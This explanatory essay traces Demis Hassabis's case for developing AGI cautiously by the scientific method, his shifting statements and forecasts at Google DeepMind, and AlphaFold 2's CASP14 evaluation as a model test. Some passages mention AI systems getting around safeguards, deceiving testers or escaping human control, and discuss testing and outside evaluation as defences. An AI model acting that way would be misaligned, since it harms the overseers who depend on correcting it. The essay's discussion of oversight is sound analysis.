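# Demis Hassabis's case for building AGI by the scientific method, and Google DeepMind's record

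## Who is making this argument, and what is it against?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind. He argues that researchers should move slowly and by controlled experiment in the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and should understand each step before taking the next. He contrasts this with the software industry's habit of releasing products early and fixing them later. He has made this case while taking part in the race to AGI that he criticises. From April 2023 to August 2026 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Google's main AI models.

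### What counts as AGI

Hassabis strictly defines AGI, a term others in the field use loosely. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he defined it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and thought it was probably a few years away. He measures against the brain because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, as he explained in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague Manyika.

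The word "all" makes this a very demanding standard. At Davos in early 2026, Hassabis gave Kantrowitz a longer list of what AGI should be able to do (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). It included producing a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, inventing a new genre of art, and even matching the bodily control of an elite athlete. Bodily control is an odd thing to count as cognitive, and the July essay does not mention it. His favourite test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

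Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems soon. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. But solving other people's problems would not be enough, and he was waiting for a system that could pose questions as good as those.

OpenAI, the rival lab behind ChatGPT, defines AGI more commercially, as a technology that can do most economically valuable tasks better than humans can, according to Perrigo (2025) in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*. A machine could meet this definition and fail the Einstein test, so two companies could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he does not want the term to become a marketing slogan. He also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence,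 by which he means abilities no human has ever had, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

The strict definition creates a difficulty for Hassabis's own argument. If a machine must match Einstein to count as AGI, many powerful and possibly dangerous systems will come first, and it is not obvious when "the last steps to AGI" begin.

### The labs and the people

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division (Gizmodo, *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*). In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled confusing investors with his business plan, which was first to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else.

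DeepMind began with games, because a game has a clear score and a program can lose thousands of times without hurting anyone. Google bought the lab in 2014 for about $500 million, according to TIME. Two results then made it famous. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, and the lab released its predictions for free.

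Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, was a team within the company's research division, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, and built TensorFlow, a widely used set of tools for training AI systems. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind.

At 12, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. At 15, he came second in a magazine competition for an internship at the video-game studio Bullfrog and got a week's work experience instead. He later returned to the studio and helped to build *Theme Park*, a game about running a fairground. He studied computer science at Cambridge, started a games company, and then took a PhD in neuroscience on memory and imagination. His research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus,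 a part of the brain that memory depends on, lose the ability to picture imagined scenes as well as past ones. In 2024, he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

Hassabis says his PhD changed how he saw himself. He had thought of himself as an engineer, but he told Manyika that in the lab he found he worked best by forming hypotheses and designing experiments to prove or disprove them. He argues that the whole AI industry should work this way.

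Four colleagues matter to the story:

- Shane Legg is the lab's Chief AGI Scientist and has been talking about AGI for more than a decade, according to the notes to a podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.
- Koray Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep learning team, took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told their staff.
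- James Manyika is the Google senior vice president responsible for research and for technology's effects on society, and he wrote the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, with Legg and Hassabis.
- Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and of its parent company, Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu reports to him without a chief executive's title of his own, as Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out.

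| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind |
| 2024 | Hassabis and Jumper win their share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| August 2026 | Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |

### Training, testing and releasing a model

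ChatGPT is a chatbot that replies in fluent prose to users' typed questions and requests. Google's counterpart is Gemini, the name of both a family of general-purpose models and the app in which people talk to them. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis. Google also uses Gemini models in its search engine.

Each product is built on a model, in this case a neural network, which is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called "weights". The weights determine what output the model gives for any input. Training a model means adjusting its weights until the outputs are good. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

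An early DeepMind experiment shows training at its simplest. The lab wanted a program, DQN, to learn *Pong*, the 1970s video game with two bats and a ball. DQN received the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, and its only guide was the score. Nobody told it where the ball was or how fast it was moving, and nobody wrote a rule for moving the bat. DQN lost every game 21–0 for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though he told the Stanford audience it may have been two. He began to wonder whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then DQN won a point, then a lot of points, then whole games.

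A language model learns from text instead. The developer trains a network to predict what comes next in a vast amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong guess. Human testers then judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they approve of more likely. Perrigo describes such models as grown from the ground up, whereas older programs were written by hand. A model's behaviour isn't written out in its code, so developers and users keep discovering new behaviours by trying things.

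That is why testing matters so much. Some tests measure how useful a model is, such as at programming or mathematics, and others measure how dangerous it is. In his July essay, Hassabis calls for tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to get around its safeguards or shows signs of deception. A test loses its value if the developer knows the questions, because the developer can then train the model for them, even by accident. Hassabis therefore wants an outside body to build held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never seen. Developers usually report their own results in a model card, a document they publish alongside the model.

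A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and answering requests from there, perhaps for a small group at first, or by publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Hassabis wants developers to keep the weights of the most powerful models private, so that they can withdraw a model if a danger is found after release. Perrigo reported in 2025 that Google followed this policy and that Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek did not. Google does publish the weights of Gemma, a separate family of smaller models, which people had downloaded more than 900 million times by August 2026.

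### Where "move fast and break things" comes from

The phrase was an early motto at Facebook. It encouraged engineers to release their work to users first and fix problems afterwards, and many start-ups copied the attitude.

This was a sensible way to run a website. Suppose an engineer introduces a bug while changing the page where people upload photographs. Complaints and error reports arrive within minutes, the engineer restores the old version, and users get it the next time they load the page. A few thousand people have lost a few minutes. Months of checking beforehand might have caught the bug, but that would have taken far more work than the bug justified, and real users would still have found problems that testers had missed. Making mistakes is an efficient way to learn when they show up quickly, do little harm and are easy to reverse.

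TIME noted that this approach helped Facebook grow to three billion users but left it unprepared when disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide spread on its platform. Unlike a photo-upload bug, these problems could cause damage among users even when the software worked exactly as its engineers intended, and no update could reverse that damage.

In a November 2022 interview with the same magazine, Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He urged his competitors to take more care with a technology he expected to be among the most powerful ever.

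Like a website, a chatbot is software on a company's servers, and many of its mistakes do little harm. If it gets a date wrong or writes a bad poem, the developer can improve the next version. Repairs are harder than on a website because there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or put a filter around it, then test again. Another argument for early release is that users find behaviours the lab missed. Hassabis accepts part of this argument, since he favours releasing models gradually to more and more people.

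His objection is strongest where a repair would come too late. A developer can stop a model from explaining how to make a deadly virus, but cannot take the explanation back from someone who already has it, or recall model weights once they are published. Hassabis also worries about more capable systems, and told Perrigo that people will need safeguards that a highly capable, self-improving system cannot move. Fixing a system afterwards assumes that its engineers still control it. That is a safe assumption for a photo-upload page, but keeping control of AGI is one of the main open problems, and a developer who gets it wrong may not get a second attempt.

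OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after that interview. The following April, Google put Hassabis in charge of its most capable AI systems and described the job as "research that will help power the next generation of our products and services".

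## What have Hassabis and his colleagues said, and how has it changed?

Hassabis criticised the Facebook motto in November 2022. Eight months earlier, before ChatGPT came out, he had said that DeepMind might one day take a more drastic precaution and stop making its systems more capable until scientists understood the ones it had.

### A pause near AGI

He said this on DeepMind's own podcast, in an episode released on 15 March 2022. The host, Professor Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," he replied, according to a listener's transcript of highlights, *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022). He said he had always imagined a "gray zone" shortly before AGI. As researchers approached it, the best thing might be to stop pushing the systems' performance and analyse them "down to minute detail". They might "even prove things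 mathematically about the system", so that they knew its limits.

Hassabis wanted the world's best minds for this work and had already approached the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao might be busy with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved problem about prime numbers, but Hassabis thought AGI was more pressing. He called his dream team "Avengers assembled", after the superheroes.

When Fry asked about DeepMind, Hassabis answered with a plan for the whole scientific world, in which performance would stop rising while understanding caught up. No later version of his case contains a clearer instruction, but he hedged it with "potentially" and "might" and did not say who would have to stop.

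He said he would recognise the gray zone by looking for a system that had a truly original idea, produced a new scientific theory that held up, or chose its own problem to solve. Readers who commented on the transcript doubted that these signs would come before AGI, or early enough to leave time for a pause. One asked why the mathematicians should wait for the signs if the work was so important and AGI might be only a decade off. Another doubted that DeepMind's internal safety committee could restrain Google once serious money was at stake.

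The commenters were right to worry about the timing. Hassabis now tests for AGI by asking whether a system could come up with general relativity, a scientific theory that was new and held up. In 2022, he described a very similar achievement as a warning sign on the way to AGI. A lab that waited for that sign before pausing could already have built AGI.

### Advice to the field

The article that TIME published in January 2023, based on the November interview, does not mention a pause. Instead, Hassabis gave other people advice about their conduct. He said that not everybody was thinking about the dangers: "It's like experimentalists, many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material." In this comparison, the danger comes from the researcher's ignorance, since a chemist who doesn't know that a flask may explode won't put a screen in front of it. Hassabis added that the public were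 the guinea pigs.

He also described DeepMind's decision to publish its Chinchilla research in early 2022. Chinchilla showed that developers had trained many of the leading models inefficiently, and how they could get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing this would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release stronger models without proper safeguards. Hassabis told the magazine that one reason for going ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true of Chinchilla, but it is also true of most advances in a crowded field, so a lab that accepts the argument once will have trouble rejecting it later. Hassabis did suggest that the industry might soon have to stop routinely publishing its findings.

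By March 2023 ChatGPT was three months old, and Google was responding by rushing out its own tools, which it had held back. Hassabis now applied the scientific method to product releases. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he said developers should use it to understand their systems before releasing them, and could put safeguards "in place beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". He wanted developers to be "bold and responsible". He said of Google's rush that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics".

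Hassabis was not much impressed by the chatbots themselves, calling them "somewhat toy demonstrations" that lacked planning, reasoning and memory. He said that generative AI was in fashion, and that anyone who had been in the field for a long time knew that fashions come and go.

Google merged its two labs the following month. On 2 May, Hassabis appeared at the *Wall Street Journal*'s Future of Everything Festival in New York, days after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology (Fox Business, *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here*). Hassabis called for developing AGI "in a cautious manner using the scientific method". He meant "very careful controlled experiments to understand what the underlying system does" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

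This is a larger demand than the one he made in March. A developer can check that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests without knowing why it refuses them, while an experiment on "the underlying system" is supposed to show the reason.

At the same festival, Hassabis said AGI would not put civilisation at risk any time soon, because the company was currently prioritising building AI into more products. Bove reported that he expected these products to change people's lives as much as the first iPhone had. The reassurance works only if product work and AGI work are separate, but Google had just put Hassabis in charge of both.

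He made the appeal most directly at an event in Toronto that October, described in Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023). "We should use the scientific method," he said, and "not do the typical Silicon Valley thing of moving fast and breaking things". In the TIME interview he had described other people as careless, but here he said "we", as the head of one of the largest labs in the race. He said the field seemed "more like the wild west", and when the moderator asked whether he missed the days when nobody talked about AI, he said he did. He also wanted an international body to monitor AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel.

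Each of these statements implies that AGI could still be developed carefully. In 2023, a listener could have believed Hassabis and asked when the controlled experiments would begin.

### From advice to regret

In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, which ended inconclusively. Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, which seemed "to be very difficult for the world to do". He gave climate change as an example of this difficulty, though sixteen months earlier he had used climate as a model for how the world might oversee AI.

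Hassabis was still calling for active caution in the spring of 2025, when he told Perrigo that nobody yet knew how likely AI systems were to escape human control. He took the disagreement among famous researchers as a sign of this uncertainty. He said the systems might turn out to be easier to control than the pessimists expected, but that researchers should measure the risk carefully and deal with it "ahead of time with as much foresight as possible". In the same interview he put AGI perhaps five to ten years away.

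He gave *WIRED* the same range that June and predicted "an era of radical abundance" if everything went well, according to Fortune (2025). Five to ten years is not long for the programme he had in mind, and his advice became harder to follow each time the forecast shortened. Researchers would have to work out how to measure a risk whose size they could not yet estimate, and governments would have to agree on standards that they had just failed to agree on in Paris.

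In August 2025 Hassabis began describing his preferred approach as something he would have done. He told *The Guardian*, which interviewed him at DeepMind's London offices (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*), that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". According to Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, the interviewer found him acting as both a booster for AI and an apologist for it, and he admitted that this had not been part of his original vision.

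### The ideal path, as he told it to Cleo Abram

In the spring of 2026, the video journalist Cleo Abram read that *Guardian* line back to Hassabis in an interview for her series *Huge Conversations*. She described how DeepMind had worked on science until ChatGPT came out, Google declared an emergency and Hassabis became responsible for consumer products as well. Then she asked him what had been gained and lost. He said her description matched how it had felt from the inside, and gave the fullest account of the path he would have preferred.

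Hassabis said "it would have been great" to approach the later stages of building AGI "using the scientific method very carefully, precisely, thoughtfully, and rigorously". Ideally, the best scientists would have worked together in a "CERN-like effort". CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators that no single university could afford. The scientists would have made sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. This would have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", but he thought the wait made sense for such an important technology.

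While the slow work on AGI continued, researchers could have built "narrow" systems such as AlphaFold, each of which does one job. Such systems can use general methods from AGI research without being general intelligences themselves. Hassabis imagined many AlphaFolds, and many companies like Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery firm that came out of DeepMind in 2021. People would have had new medicines, energy sources and materials from them.

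If narrow tools such as AlphaFold and its successors can find most of the cures before AGI is built, far fewer people will die because of the delay. This answers the obvious objection that, if AGI will cure diseases, every year of delay means more deaths and twenty years would mean a great many.

It is uncertain whether they can. AlphaFold has changed research. Hassabis told Abram that more than three million scientists use it, and that it can predict a protein's shape in seconds, which once took a laboratory years. Drug development has been slower. He said that a drug takes ten years to develop on average, that only about one candidate in ten gets through all the clinical stages, and that Isomorphic was working on 18 or 19 drug programmes. In October 2026 the company was still planning its first human trial, which it hoped to start by the end of the year, according to the Chinese news site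 The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026). Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main thing slowing it down.

Narrow systems have their own dangers. The TIME article mentioned researchers who had built an AI system to design drugs and found they could easily use it to design deadly chemicals. Building only narrow systems like AlphaFold would avoid the risk of a general system slipping out of control, but society would still have to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them.

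Hassabis begins his explanation of why the ideal path failed by saying that he and other researchers had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language, concepts and abstractions. Instead, the transformer was enough, with some reinforcement learning (training by reward, the method behind DQN) added. Several labs had such systems, and OpenAI scaled one up and released it. He gave OpenAI credit for that, but thought even it had not expected ChatGPT to spread as it did. He said that people who build a system know its flaws so well that they fail to see how useful it might be to others. His own remarks about toy demonstrations, three months after ChatGPT came out, fit that description.

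The result was a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", along with rivalry between the United States and China. But Hassabis also listed benefits of the race. Progress was faster, which helped the good uses of AI as well as the bad. The public could use technology only three to six months behind what the labs had, so society could get used to AI in stages instead of facing AGI suddenly. And millions of users find faults that a lab's own testers miss. These benefits are substantial, and a closed effort modelled on CERN would have given up at least some of them.

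"It's not the way I dreamed about years ago," Hassabis said. He called himself a scientist first, but also a pragmatic engineer who had to deal with the world as he found it.

Hassabis had described parts of this plan by 2022, before events made it impossible. In the podcast that year, he already talked about gathering great scientists and insisted on understanding the systems. Alan Eustace, the executive who led Google's first visit to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis wanted to understand the social consequences of AI "before the technology was invented, not after the technology was deployed". The narrow tools and the extra decade or two, which show the plan's drawbacks and who would have benefited in the meantime, are harder to find in his earlier statements.

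In 2022 Hassabis said the time for a pause would be when AGI was near. His 2026 account doesn't include a pause, although he told Abram that the field is now in "the latter stages" of building AGI, which by his own description is the time for one. He spoke of the careful approach mostly as something that would have been good. At Davos that January he had supported a pause only if other developers joined in. His July essay again gave advice, but about testing and release.

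Hassabis is not always regretful. At Stanford in June 2026, the interviewer asked him what had gone according to plan since 2010 and what had not. McDowell recorded him replying that the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". In the same conversation, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and said that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. The two answers are compatible because his prediction that AGI was achievable has held up very well, despite his disappointed hopes for how people would build it.

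### A shortening forecast

Over the same period Hassabis has kept bringing his forecast for AGI closer. The last column of the table shows the arrival date each forecast implies, counting from when he made it.

| Date | Setting | Forecast | AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | DeepMind podcast | "in the next decade or two" | 2032–2042 |
| May 2023 | *Wall Street Journal* festival | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | by 2033 |
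| Spring 2025 | TIME | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| June 2025 | *WIRED* | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | Axios | four years or sooner | by 2030 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The estimates have shortened partly because time has passed. A person who expects AGI in 2030 will say "eight years" in 2022 and "four years" in 2026 without having changed his mind. Hassabis has described his own record in roughly this way. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said on the 20VC podcast that his view had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted AGI would take twenty years, and that "we're pretty much on track".

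That is a fair description of Legg's forecast, but not of the forecasts Hassabis gave in public. The middle of his range moved from about 2037 in 2022 to about 2029 by October 2026. Between June and October 2026 alone, the far end moved from 2031 to 2029. In the October interview, The Paper reported, he said that he kept moving his timetable closer. Kanchwala (2026) quoted him in her headline, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

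His list of what AI systems lack has changed less than his predicted dates for AGI. In March 2023 he named planning, reasoning and memory. On the 20VC podcast three years later he named continual learning (learning after training ends), long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. Only reasoning has dropped off the list. His forecast therefore depends on people solving, within a few years, at least two problems that he already thought were "really big" in 2023. That isn't absurd, given how quickly AI systems improved at language.

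His public statements became more urgent, as did his timeline for AGI. In May 2026 he told the audience at Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", a point at which machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to follow. He warned that society had only a few years left to prepare, as Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026). In June he called for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with AI. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that governments that legislate before they understand the technology will almost certainly get it wrong, and that he thought bad regulation was worse than none, according to The Paper. A government could try to follow both pieces of advice, but it would have only two or three years to understand the technology and then regulate it.

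The "decade or even two decades" that he mentioned to Abram looks very long compared with these forecasts. If the present race leads to AGI in 2029, the careful path would have led to it between 2039 and 2049. The first few of those years fall within the range he gave in 2022 for ordinary progress, so part of what now sounds like a very long delay is a timetable he considered normal then.

In the October interview, Hassabis also defined winning as helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported. His definition did not include getting there first. In 2022 he had proposed stopping to study the systems to make safety more likely. By 2026 safety was still the goal, but almost no time remained for such a study.

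### Do his colleagues make the same case?

Shane Legg has talked mostly about when AGI will come and how intelligent it will become. He told Fry in February 2022 that he had always put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50%, and that if it did not come within a decade it might take three, according to the podcast transcript. In *The Arrival of AGI*, a later episode of the same podcast, he said that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit and that AI systems would go far beyond it. These predictions give a reason to be careful, since a system far more intelligent than its makers would be hard to correct, but they don't include a proposal to go slower.

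Another colleague, the DeepMind researcher David Silver, described a route to AGI that is hard to combine with understanding every step. *Reward is Enough*, a paper he had co-written, proposed that reinforcement learning alone might lead to general intelligence. Critics, including Raia Hadsell, then the lab's director of robotics, wondered what reward could teach a machine everything. Silver told Fry that the choice might hardly matter, because if you put almost any reward into a system in a complex enough environment, "amazing things will happen just in maximizing that reward".

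Silver called this a hypothesis and said he could not guarantee it would work. Testing a hypothesis is scientific, but in his version the researchers set up the conditions and intelligence emerges, and they could succeed without being able to explain what they had made. One reader of the transcript was alarmed that Silver seemed content for future systems to pursue many different goals and did not mention what might happen if some of those goals were bad for people. In his own episode a month later, Hassabis said that a general system would need something like a set of values, and that philosophers, psychologists and sociologists should help define them.

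James Manyika comes closest to sharing Hassabis's interest in science, though he mostly treats science as a use for AI. Their joint article in Fortune (November 2024) presented AlphaFold as the solution to a problem that could once take a doctoral student an entire PhD for a single protein. When Manyika later interviewed him, Hassabis called the scientific method "arguably the most important idea humanity has ever had" (Hassabis and Manyika). Both men believe that AI will transform science, but that belief doesn't require a view on how slowly anyone should build AGI. Hassabis connected the two ideas in the plan he described to Abram, in which people would use AI tools for science during the years of waiting for AGI.

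Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai speak from the side of the company that has to ship products. When Kavukcuoglu returned to the lab's podcast after seven years, Google DeepMind (2026) called the episode "Gemini and the path to AGI". Gemini is both a general system and a product, whereas on the ideal path Hassabis described, the products would have been narrow tools and the general system would have stayed in the laboratory.

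When Pichai announced the merger in April 2023, he said the new unit would aim to be "bold and responsible" in its work on general AI. This is a weaker standard than the one in Hassabis's scientific-method case. A company can meet it by testing a model for a few weeks and then releasing it, even if nobody understands how the model works. Hassabis makes understanding a condition of going further, so his standard can require a company to wait.

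Like the executives, Hassabis used the slogan. He did so a month before the merger, in an Axios interview where he also said that developers should understand their systems before releasing them.

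## What would building AGI by the scientific method require?

Hassabis gave his fullest description of the scientific method to Manyika, saying it means being "extremely rigorous and careful with your tests" and with any claims about the systems. He said researchers should use it to learn what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they carry, then put guardrails on the systems and study those too. He acknowledged that the rival "hacker mentality" of building first has its place and is "amazing for progress".

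It would be hard to catch a lab breaking a rule this general, because it doesn't define a careful test or specify what should happen when one goes badly. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, were more specific in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They wrote that a science has theories that people can turn into testable hypotheses, and that scientists keep improving its instruments, which give consistent results that also hold outside the laboratory.

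### Five requirements

Those criteria, and what Hassabis has said since 2022, lead to five requirements that an outsider could check.

| Requirement | A lab breaks it if |
|---|---|
| Understand a system before building a stronger one | it trains the next model when it can't predict how the current one will behave in new situations |
| State in advance what a test must show | it chooses or moves the pass mark after seeing the score |
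| Publish enough for others to check | readers can't find out how many trials it ran, how many failed and what counted as a failure |
| Let outsiders test independently | it picks the questions or can block the results |
| Stop when a result is bad | it carries on as planned and explains the result away |

Scientists usually show they understand something by predicting what it will do when they change it. An engineer who understands a bridge can say what load would break it before it opens to traffic. An AI lab working this way would have to write down how it expects its current model to behave in new situations, and why, then test those predictions before training a stronger model.

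Nobody can explain everything about a system, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. A reasonable standard would be to understand any behaviour that could do serious harm. Hassabis has asked for more, including mathematical proofs about a system and experiments on what "the underlying system" does. Weidinger and colleagues instead recommend studying how models behave in real settings, because it is hard to trace a model's output back to a design choice. They say it can help to treat models as black boxes. A lab could follow their advice well and still not understand its model in the sense Hassabis meant.

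Early drug approvals treated a lack of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators began to require larger trials and plans registered in advance, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, wants AI developers to register their plans too, including the harms they are testing for, the failure rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the questions and which results will decide the matter.

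Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus. Before the test, it would state how many amateurs will take part and how much better those with the model must do than those without it for the lab to hold back the release. A lab that decides this afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable.

Publication lets other scientists repeat the work and find mistakes. An AI lab can't publish everything, since Hassabis wants developers to keep the weights of powerful models private, and publishing test questions would spoil them for later use. A lab can safely publish the number of failures and trials in its tests, but developers often leave these out. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot model, that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt,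 or 1,640 answers, and the card did not include how many of those were harmful. Kaur pointed out that readers therefore can't work out the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

Independent testing protects against self-deception as well as fraud. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators the sort of access their own employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a company may have been using a dangerous model internally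 for months. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its systems and responds to trouble. Apollo tests AI systems and hopes to become one of these evaluators, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about timing is good.

Evaluators need more than access, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could read all of a developer's files and learn little if nobody had agreed what she was checking. Apollo proposes that the developer make a specific safety claim, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify.

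The most expensive requirement for a company is stopping training or a release. Drug trials often have a safety board that can end them early, and regulators can also act after a product is on sale. Weidinger and colleagues note that manufacturers had recalled millions of defective cars and tyres in the United States by the early 1980s. They also describe how reports of heart inflammation after covid vaccination led officials to add a warning and adjust the dose for males aged 12 to 17. An AI lab would need someone with the power to stop work on a model, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on releasing it. It would also need a rule for starting again. If engineers retrain a model until it passes the test it failed, it may have learned only to pass that test, so the lab should retest it with new questions.

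### A test that worked: AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

DeepMind has already taken part in an experiment that met most of these requirements, although other people designed it. In the early 1990s, computational biologists were reporting rapid progress in working out a protein's shape from its sequence, but their methods did poorly in practice. Some researchers may have "predicted" shapes they already knew. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts how a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a contest in 1994 to find out how good the methods were. The contest, Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), takes place every two years.

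The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently worked out but not released, or are still working out, so competitors can't look up the answers. Competitors typically get three weeks to send back predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, seeing only a number for each team so that they can't favour teams they know. The organisers also choose proteins that are usually harder to predict than a recently solved one picked at random from the public database.

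The usual score is called GDT-TS. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as they can. They measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position, then average the percentages of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 96% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 96 + 100) / 4 = 84. Roughly speaking, a score of 20 is little better than random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

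Progress largely stalled between the fifth CASP contest and the twelfth. DeepMind won the thirteenth, in 2018, with the first AlphaFold, but the model gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. For the fourteenth, in 2020, the team entered a completely different model, AlphaFold 2, which had a median score of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60.

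In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) measured the typical error in the predicted position of a protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5%. Over 87 protein domains (sections of a protein), AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16 Å. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 Å, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.0 Å. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck.

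The predictions were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unknown team was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check this with a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their X-ray data for almost a decade. No one could have leaked the structure because it was still unknown. When they used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved it readily.

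DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code in July 2021. Outside groups could then run it on proteins newer than its training data, as *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* describes. (DeepMind was slower to release the code for AlphaFold 3.) Jumper and colleagues also reported that AlphaFold 2 was less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and that it did much worse on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of protein.

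AlphaFold 2 therefore did very well on criteria set in advance, publication and outside testing. It is less clear that anyone understood it. The team removed parts of the network to measure how much each contributed, and followed a prediction through 192 intermediate shapes, but this did not give them a theory of how proteins fold. Lupas and colleagues considered it a matter of semantics whether a solution should include understanding. That view is fair for a biologist who needs only the shape, but Hassabis's argument about AGI depends on people understanding a system well enough to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has tested it.

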